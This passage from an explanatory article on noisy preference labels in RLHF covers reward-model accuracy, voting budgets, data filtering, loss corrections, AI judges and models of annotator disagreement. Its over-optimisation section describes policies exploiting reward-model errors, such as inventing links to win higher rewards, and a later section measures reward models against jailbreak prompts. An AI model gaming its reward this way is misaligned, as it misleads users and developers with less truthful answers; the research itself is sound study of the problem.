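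With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks stronger than it would in a new experiment. The differences between policies were small too. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the best policy scored 1216, the worst 1172, and the original model 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no clear improvement.

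Accuracy on noisy test labels can still be a useful guide to which reward model is better. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. At 24.5% flips, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 70% and 65%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5, so it takes a larger test set to detect.

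Systematic errors are harder to detect in this experiment because both the accuracy labels and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena users. A reward model that shared those users' bias toward a particular style could do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, accuracy on human labels predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy at picking objectively correct answers predicted them as well as before.

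### How the policy exploits the reward model's errors

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while the real quality of its responses stops improving or falls. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the policy can raise its reward by producing responses that the reward model overrates.

Random label errors can create such opportunities. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 undesirable quirks, such as an irrelevant quotation at the end of a response. Each quirk appears in only nine comparisons, and annotators would reject it every time if they made no mistakes. If 24.5% of labels are flipped at random, about 45 of the quirks would win most of their comparisons by chance, and a reward model could learn to favour them.

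Forty-five mistakes about rare features would hardly affect overall accuracy. But random errors in the labels have become consistent errors in the reward model, and the policy may learn to repeat some of these quirks, because it tries many responses during training and the algorithm reinforces those that score highest. With 99 comparisons for each, almost no quirk would win a majority by chance.

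Early experiments linked over-optimisation to noisy labels. In 2023, Yann Dubois and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, which uses language models as simulated annotators. When GPT-4 supplied consistent labels, they didn't see the over-optimisation that occurred with human labels. It appeared once they used a varied group of simulated annotators and randomly flipped 25% of the choices. Later that year, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested reward models with 25% of labels flipped, but they found over-optimisation without the flips too. So clean labels alone don't prevent over-optimisation, because a policy can still move towards kinds of responses that the training data barely covered.

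Frick and colleagues saw the same problem in more recent reward models. They had each model choose the best of up to 32 answers. On a programming benchmark, many models chose worse answers as the number of options grew, even though a larger set is more likely to include a correct answer. The team didn't control the noise in the models' training labels, so the results don't show whether flipped labels were responsible. Frick and colleagues caution that over-optimisation may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score, than in DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses.

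A policy can also exploit a bias that the reward model learned from its annotators. If annotators favour responses that contain links but never open the links, a policy that invents links will get higher rewards. The same annotators may also prefer its responses when they evaluate the finished model, so the developers would see an improvement even though the responses had become less truthful.

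## Which remedies for noisy labels work?

More data is usually the most dependable remedy for random errors. Filters, modified losses and AI labels have all helped in some tests, but the gains are often small, and researchers often measure them with other models instead of people. None of these remedies reliably removes a bias that most annotators share.

### More comparisons or more votes

A team with a fixed budget can pay for one label on each of many comparisons, or several labels on each of fewer. If annotators agree 72.6% of the time and every disagreement comes from an independent mistake, 16.4% of single labels are wrong. A majority vote of three annotators cuts that to 7.2%.

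The extra comparisons still help more when training a reward model. The table applies the formula for effective dataset size, (1 − 2ε)², to a budget of 30,000 labels.

| How the team spends 30,000 labels | Comparisons | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 30,000 | 16.4% | 13,600 |
| Two labels each, and a third if they differ | 13,200 | 7.2% | 9,700 |
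| Three labels each | 10,000 | 7.2% | 7,300 |

Single labels provide 1.85 times as much information as three votes on a third of the comparisons. Under these assumptions, they provide between 1.33 and 3 times as much at any flip rate below 50%. The middle row gives the same majority labels as the last row with fewer votes, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree.

Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label per comparison for most of their data, despite the gains from voting, because they wanted to label as many comparisons as possible.

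Voting becomes the better choice when new comparisons are scarce or expensive. If only 10,000 comparisons exist, two more votes on each raise the information they carry from the equivalent of 4,500 error-free comparisons to 7,300. Three votes per comparison also give more information for the money than one if writing a prompt and generating two responses costs more than 2.2 labels. That threshold falls to about one label if the team buys the third vote only when the first two differ. Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, which can easily take longer than choosing between two responses.

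Developers also need several labels per item if they want to find contested items.

### How many annotators a test set needs

The best way to spend a labeling budget can differ between test sets and training data because they serve different purposes. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice for test sets using patterns of disagreement from real datasets. In each simulation, model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's were partly noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of labels that would show A to be better with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

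They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human distribution. The table shows the smallest budget that worked for each measure and the number of labels per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Source of the disagreement patterns | Accuracy | Total variation |
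|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, with annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

One or two labels per item usually gave the best accuracy. But for a 12-option question about job-related tweets, 100 labels per item worked best, probably because the most common answer is hard to identify from a few votes.

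Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the study for a wider audience and warn that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion. To improve accuracy, they recommend adding more items before adding more annotators per item.

The largest numbers in the table should be treated with caution. At 80 labels per item, 500 labels cover only six conversations, which can't represent the variety of requests a chatbot receives. The simulation draws every item from the same distribution, so it doesn't show what such a small test would miss. It also gives the models more answers per item whenever it adds human labels, so part of the benefit may come from measuring the models better. Pandita and colleagues did not collect new labels to check their recommendations, because of the cost.

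Other studies support both strategies. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable results from one rating per document than from two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make model comparisons more reproducible with a fixed budget.

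These calculations can be too optimistic if they treat every label as coming from a new person. A strict annotator is likely to be strict on many items, so adding items doesn't average out that person's strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this. For one measure of error, the best number of annotators rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The total number of labels needed also rose.

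### Dropping weak labels and weak annotators

Removing the least reliable labels makes a dataset smaller and doesn't always improve the reward model trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to record their confidence on a nine-point scale, then set a threshold for each annotator above which they expected labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful for training the reward model than the others, but leaving them out made it less accurate. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

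For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, with 10% of the labels wrong in one half and 30% wrong in the other. The whole dataset is worth about 3,600 error-free comparisons, while the better half alone is worth 3,200. If 40% of the labels in the worse half were wrong, the whole dataset would be worth only 2,500, and dropping that half would help. In this example, dropping the worse half helps once its error rate exceeds about one third.

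Giving the noisy half less weight is better than keeping it at full weight or dropping it. With ideal weights, the dataset is worth 4,000 comparisons in the first case and 3,400 in the second. But the ideal weights depend on the error rates, which are hard to know because an annotator who often disagrees with colleagues may be careless or hold a minority view.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered the labels they used to choose between reward models by the confidence threshold. Cleaner test labels make it easier to see a difference between two models, but a test with only confident labels gives less information about performance on close pairs.

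Selecting only comparisons with high agreement can also produce a less accurate reward model than selecting comparisons with a range of agreement levels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate.

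Gooding and Mansoor argue that annotators agree most when one response is obviously better, and that a model can tell the two responses in such pairs apart using superficial clues. In one pair, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary. They split 11 to 11 on another pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip. A reward model trained only on obvious pairs doesn't learn to make fine distinctions, but an evenly split pair gives it no consistent answer to learn.

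The range of agreement wasn't better in every respect. The table shows how closely the best version of each reward model matched expert ratings when ranking summaries of news articles. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
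| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement did much worse on factual consistency than the one trained on high-agreement pairs. The model trained on a random selection did fairly well on all four qualities, so the study gives little reason to filter by agreement at all. The accuracy test also favoured the random and mixed selections, because its comparisons came from a random sample with a similar mix of easy and hard pairs.

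Filtering can also make annotators look more consistent than they were. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five preferences for each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped pairs where even these were far apart. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.84, then to 0.88 after they also removed pairs with an average preference of zero.

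Much of that rise is automatic. If four annotators answer −3, 1, 1 and 2, this procedure deletes the −3 and the remaining three agree well, whether the −3 was a slip or came from the only annotator who noticed a serious fault. The filtered data may still be better for training, but the kappa of 0.88 doesn't measure how often two new annotators would agree.

### Letting reward models find the errors

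When each comparison has only one label, researchers can't measure disagreement between annotators, so some look for labels that conflict with reward models' scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, presenting the comparisons in a different order each time. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label.

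Some pairs of responses had almost the same score. When a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, one response asked what kind of running they were interested in and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The scores differed by an average of 0.003. However, when a user asked for a singer's home address, the refusal scored 9.2 points above the response that claimed to give it.

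The team divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation data, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

This is good evidence that the ensemble found labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, but weaker evidence that the annotators were wrong. The team's analysis used validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so the results partly show that the ensemble and GPT-4 favour the same responses. All ten models also learned from the same annotators' labels, so the ensemble, like Cleanlab, could flag the few correct labels that go against a bias the annotators share.

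In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for some of the methods. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

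| Which labels count as suspect | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected response | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest gaps from eight reward models trained on the dataset | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
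| Most of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six prefer the rejected response | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the labels that most of the six public reward models rejected was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Removing labels also beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 tests that compared the two. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that this vote flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Flipping the label can't fix a poor prompt, and it adds an error when the original label was right.

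But one result suggests that chance or unstable training affected these scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule, which removes labels that all six models reject, lowered the score from 6.3 to 3.3, while the majority rule raised it to 8.5. The majority rule removes all of the same labels and more, so label quality alone is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

The best method also uses outside information, from six public reward models that Yeh and Li chose from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. A seventh reward model then graded the results. If all seven share a bias toward certain responses, removing labels that conflict with that bias would raise the score whether or not the labels were wrong. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's judgements against people's on 50 examples from Anthropic's data, but they had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many removals were correct.

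GPT-4o also compared responses from models trained on the cleaned data with responses from models trained on the original data. Models trained on data cleaned with the majority-removal method won or tied in 65% to 77% of cases. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models would each score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest gaps produced a win-or-tie rate of 68% even though the average score fell.

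With four other base models, the majority-removal method always raised the score on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Developers should therefore test a filter on their own dataset before relying on it. Yeh and Li say that removing 20% to 30% of the data is best, but for the two methods they tested at several removal levels, the average score was highest at 10% in four of eight cases.

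### Learning from the strength of a preference

When annotators record how much better one response is than another, their rating gives a clue to how reliable their choice is. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing these ratings to a winner and a loser as the most common practice, which discards that clue.

Meta kept the information when it developed Llama 2, by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

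loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) − m )

In the stronger of two versions that Meta tested, the margin m was 3 if the annotator called the winner significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. If the reward model already scores the winner 3 points higher, training on the label hardly changes the scores without a margin. A margin of 3 makes training widen the gap about ten times as strongly, so the model learns to separate clear pairs by more than close ones.

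The margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness pairs only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can affect reinforcement learning. Meta later dropped it for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin's benefit diminished as the data grew.

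Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried multiplying the whole loss by the strength of the preference instead. A pair with a much better response then counts three times as much as a pair with a slightly better one. This doesn't require any particular score gap. If annotators make fewer mistakes when they express a strong preference, this weighting resembles the one that makes the best use of noisy data.

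| Loss | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on its hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| With a margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by preference strength | 92.7% | 83.5% |

All these models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same HelpSteer2-Preference data. When the team first trained the model to predict helpfulness ratings, the order was similar, at 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. Multiplying the loss seems to be the better way to use preference strength here, but differences of about a point could partly come from the choice of settings or chance in training.

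Both losses treat "much better" as three times "slightly better", a ratio that the developers chose. Ordinal regression avoids this by learning cut-offs from the data. It might learn that annotators usually say "slightly better" when the score gap is between 0 and 0.8, and "better" when it is between 0.8 and 2.5. In Afsharrad and colleagues' 2026 experiments on preference strength, models trained this way made fewer and much smaller ranking mistakes than models trained with the standard loss.

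All these methods depend on annotators using the scale in similar ways. If one person calls every difference "much better", multiplying the loss gives that person up to three times as much influence as a more cautious colleague. A strong preference can also reflect bias, as when annotators who are impressed by invented sources confidently choose the response that contains them.

### Changing the loss to allow for flips

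Another approach keeps every label but changes how much the reward model trusts it. Write ℓ(y) for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and ℓ(−y) for the loss on the opposite label. Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − α)ℓ(y) + αℓ(−y)

With α = 0.1, the reward model is trained on a recorded choice of A as if 90% of annotators had chosen A and 10% had chosen B. If all of a pair's labels favour A, the ideal score gap is then 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening the gap without limit.

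Less certain targets help when a model becomes too confident. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on the 10% of their data with the largest score gaps, and the training loss fell almost to zero as the model learned superficial patterns. Making the targets less certain significantly improved its performance on validation data.

Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of random flips, however. Flips already move the recorded shares towards one half, and smoothing moves the model's predictions further in the same direction. To recover the original preference, the loss has to subtract the expected effect of the flips:

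corrected loss = [ (1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO, a variant of DPO for noisy labels, uses this correction. Suppose A really is better, the model scores it 2 points above B, and 20% of labels are wrong. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label says A and 2.13 if it says B. The corrected losses are:

- label says A: (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6 = −0.54
- label says B: (0.8 × 2.13 − 0.2 × 0.13)/0.6 = 2.79

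The label is A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the loss with the correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.53.

The correction needs the right value of ε. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, so A wins 65% of the recorded choices. The table shows what a reward model with plenty of data would learn about this pair.

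| Method | Inferred share preferring A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ordinary loss | 65% | 0.62 |
| Corrected, assuming ε = 0.1 | 69% | 0.79 |
| Corrected, assuming ε = 0.2 (the true rate) | 75% | 1.10 |
| Corrected, assuming ε = 0.3 | 88% | 1.95 |
| Corrected, assuming ε = 0.35 or more | 100% | No limit |

Underestimating the flip rate corrects only part of the problem, while overestimating it makes the model overconfident. If the estimate is 35% or higher, the assumed flips account for all of B's votes, so training widens the gap without limit.

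Developers rarely know ε, because they can't infer it from an agreement rate alone. If annotators disagree because they want different things, the corrected loss treats sincere minority votes as mistakes and exaggerates the majority's preference.

Even with the right ε, the correction doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels, so the team still needs more data. The correction can also make memorisation worse. If a comparison has only one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model assigns that label a probability closer to 1, whereas the ordinary loss can't fall below zero. Developers may need to stop training early or penalise large score gaps.

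In Yeh and Li's tests, robust DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. On Anthropic's data, for example, robust DPO averaged 4.2 and ordinary DPO 6.0. Removing suspect labels by majority vote raised robust DPO's scores, but not to the level ordinary DPO reached on the uncleaned data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust DPO's correction, since nobody knows the true flip rates, but it gives developers little reason to expect the method to improve results automatically.

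The correction fails when errors are systematic. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators choose a worse response because it contains an impressive but broken link. If the developers assume that 16% of labels are flipped at random, the corrected loss trains the reward model to predict that 94% of people prefer that response, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

### When some pairs are noisier than others

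A single flip rate also describes real data poorly, because annotators make more mistakes on close or technical pairs. Suppose all careful readers would prefer A on two pairs, but 5% of labels are wrong on the easy pair and 35% on the hard one. A correction that uses the average error rate of 20% infers that only 75% of careful readers would prefer A on the hard pair, and it sets no limit on the score gap for the easy pair.

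Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried traditional methods for learning from noisy labels and concluded that these methods are generally a poor fit for preference data, because they assume that noise doesn't depend on the item. Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair would solve this, but one label per pair isn't enough for that, so the method also needs other information, such as the annotator's stated confidence or other models' scores.

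The filter that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026 checks each label individually for signs of error instead of applying one error rate to all of them. In the tests with artificially flipped labels, it improved reward models much more than the policies trained with them. Like Cleanlab, it can mistake a sincere minority view for an error and miss a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

### Replacing human labels with AI labels

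Developers can also ask a language model to relabel doubtful comparisons or to label the whole dataset. This is cheaper than hiring annotators, and fatigue doesn't affect the model's labels. Its agreement with people depends heavily on the pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel Anthropic's validation data after sorting the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, averaged across ten reward models.

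| Group of 500 validation comparisons | GPT-4 agrees with the human label |
|---|---|
| Largest gaps in favour of the human choice | 96% |
| Gaps near zero | 54% |
| Largest gaps against the human choice | 16% |

GPT-4 adds little on the pairs where a second opinion is most needed, since 54% is close to chance. On the pairs in the last row, GPT-4 and the reward models both disagree with the annotator. The annotator may have made an obvious mistake, but only a person who checks the pair without seeing either label can confirm it.

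In Yeh and Li's benchmark, flipping the label when GPT-4o preferred the rejected response lowered the average score on all four datasets, while removing those comparisons raised it on three. When Yeh and Li looked at cases where GPT-4o and the six reward models disagreed, they found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. If both were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, and its choice was close to random.

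AI judges also have biases, such as favoring a response because of its position. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a chatbot test graded by language models, in which this position bias ranged from 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. They contrast this with the HelpSteer2-Preference data, in which people preferred the second response 5 percentage points more often than the first. Newer models may do better, and developers can reduce position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Yeh and Li did. But swapping the order doesn't reduce a preference for long or confident answers.

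Using several AI judges is less of a safeguard than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that each had labels from 100 people. The nine models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The task differs from choosing the better of two responses, but the finding is a warning for any method that counts models' votes, including the vote of six reward models in PrefCleanBench.

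Shared errors can raise agreement between judges while lowering the accuracy of their majority vote. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of items, and the majority is right 98% of the time. Each judge could also be right 80% of the time if all nine were wrong together on 15% of items, perhaps because they all prefer longer responses, and made occasional independent mistakes on the rest. Any two would then agree on 91% of items, but the majority would be right only 85% of the time.

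A developer who chose between the two panels by agreement would pick the worse one. Consistency can also mislead when judging a single model, which may give the same answer every time only because it applies the same bias.

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers generate and label obvious comparisons automatically and pay people to judge the difficult ones. This makes sense if the automatically labeled pairs really are obvious, for example because one summary is ungrammatical. People should still label a random sample of these pairs without seeing the models' labels. The sample should include pairs on which all the models agree, because a bias the models share would otherwise go unnoticed there.

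## Can a reward model represent disagreement?

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model that gives each response a single score moves the two scores closer together, just as it would if every annotator found the responses nearly equal. Researchers have tried to address this by predicting a range of scores for each response, or a separate score for each group of annotators. Some of these models identify contested items better than standard ones do, but a developer still has to decide what the policy should say.

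### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose a model could respond to the burglary victim's question about the door lock by explaining how thieves open the lock, advising on locks that resist the method, or refusing. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the explanation first, the advice second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the advice first, the refusal second and the explanation last. The table adds an invented benefit for each group.

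| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 60% | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Advice | 70% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

Most people prefer the explanation to either alternative, and it has the highest average benefit. But a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited data would score the advice 0.31 points above the explanation, and so would predict that 58% of people prefer the advice, when only 40% do.

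*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result about "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator was. With hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking by average win rate.

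The proof uses the fact that, when training converges, each response's predicted wins, summed over all the alternatives, equal its actual wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response that wins more often must end up with a higher score. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give any response any score.

The advice scores highest because everyone prefers it to the refusal. If the developers left the refusal out of the dataset, the explanation would score higher than the advice, even though no annotator's preferences had changed. The choice of which responses to compare can therefore determine what the policy learns to say.

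The advice may well be a sensible compromise, but a developer who meant to follow the majority or maximise average benefit would unknowingly have done neither. Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer the refusal to the advice, the advice's win rate would drop to 40% and their favourite would rank first.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

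The ranking matches average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. Contested responses break this condition because opinions about them vary more. No method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if half of annotators gain 3 from a response and half lose 1, they split evenly on whether they want it, and the average benefit is 1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, they still split evenly, but the average benefit is −1.

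### Split and unanimous pairs get similar scores

Zhang and colleagues, who sorted disputed comparisons by cause, also tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each model gave to whichever response it favoured.

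| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators preferred different responses | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly preferred different responses | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

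On MultiPref, the models were as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones, and slightly more confident when the dispute was strong. On HelpSteer2, they were only 2 to 4 points less confident about disputed pairs. They gave lower probabilities to ties, so their confidence reflected how similar two responses were, but not whether annotators disagreed.

On MultiPref, training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence by 12 points on agreed pairs and 14 on disputed ones, when it should have pulled only the disputed pairs towards 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't force the two drops to be similar, because a model could give equal scores to two responses that split people evenly. The models apparently didn't learn to recognise such pairs from the text.

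### Training on the share of votes

A soft label replaces the single winner with the share of annotators who chose a response. If v is the share who chose A, the loss becomes

loss = −[ v · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − v) · log σ(r(B) − r(A)) ]

If three of four annotators chose A, v is 0.75 and the loss is lowest when A scores 1.10 points above B. Training on the majority label would keep widening the gap. Training on each of the four labels separately has the same effect as the soft label, because their losses average to this formula. The "all labels" columns above therefore also show that soft labels make the model more cautious, but not specifically about contested items.

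A share based on a few votes is also a rough estimate. If 75% of people prefer A, four annotators will be unanimous for A about 32% of the time and split evenly about 21%. Careless mistakes also count as votes, so a soft label can make them look like minority opinions.

### A mean and a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting two numbers for each response instead of one: the mean μ of people's opinions and their spread s, measured as a standard deviation. The chance that someone prefers A is then

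P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. In the lock example, the explanation has a mean of 6 and a spread of 4.9, while the advice has a mean of 5 and no spread. The formula predicts that 58% prefer the explanation, close to the true 60%. It does worse on the explanation against the refusal, predicting 85% instead of 60%. A bell curve describes two opposed camps poorly, and the formula treats opinions of the two responses as unrelated. A second version predicts a probability for each of ten score levels, which can at least describe two camps.

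The team tested both versions on Anthropic's data, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. At first the data had little hidden context, because the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

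The test used 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher. The cautious versions rank responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted range instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
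| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Jailbreaks fell only when the predicted range was used to penalise responses on which the two standards conflicted. The cautious ten-level model preferred the harmful response in 25 cases, against 47 for the single-score model trained on the same labels. The cautious mean-and-spread model did so in 38 cases, a much less certain improvement.

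The predicted ranges also showed that the labels mixed two standards. In the mean-and-spread model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness labels and 77% after training on harmlessness labels, but only 53% after training on both. A developer could use such a drop to detect that annotators were following different standards, even if nobody had recorded which standard each annotator used.

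Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use the strength of each preference. A difference of less than 0.5 points between two responses counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. They also account for the fact that people who like one response tend to like similar ones. For HelpSteer2, they trained another model to predict how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

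The detection score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with a strong dispute as more divisive than a pair without one. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
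| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, with preference strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five rating levels | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Using preference strength brought accuracy back to the level of a single-score model. The gains in detection are real but modest, since even the best model would put a disputed pair and an undisputed one in the wrong order about 35% of the time. With around 70 strongly disputed pairs in each test set, each detection score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.58 is too small to be meaningful.

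### Why comparisons don't fix the size of the spread

A model that learns only which response won each comparison can't determine how large the spread is. If A and B have means of 2 and 1 and each has a spread of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people prefer A. Means of 20 and 10 with spreads of 10 give the same 76%. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same number never changes a prediction, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale. In practice the problem is worse, because many responses appear in only one comparison, and a single result can't show which of the two responses is divisive.

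*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels to each response, called anchors. One records whether the response is above a low standard, such as "acceptable", and the other whether it is above a high standard, such as "excellent". Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 31% excellent, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Because the standards are fixed, rescaled scores would no longer fit the answers.

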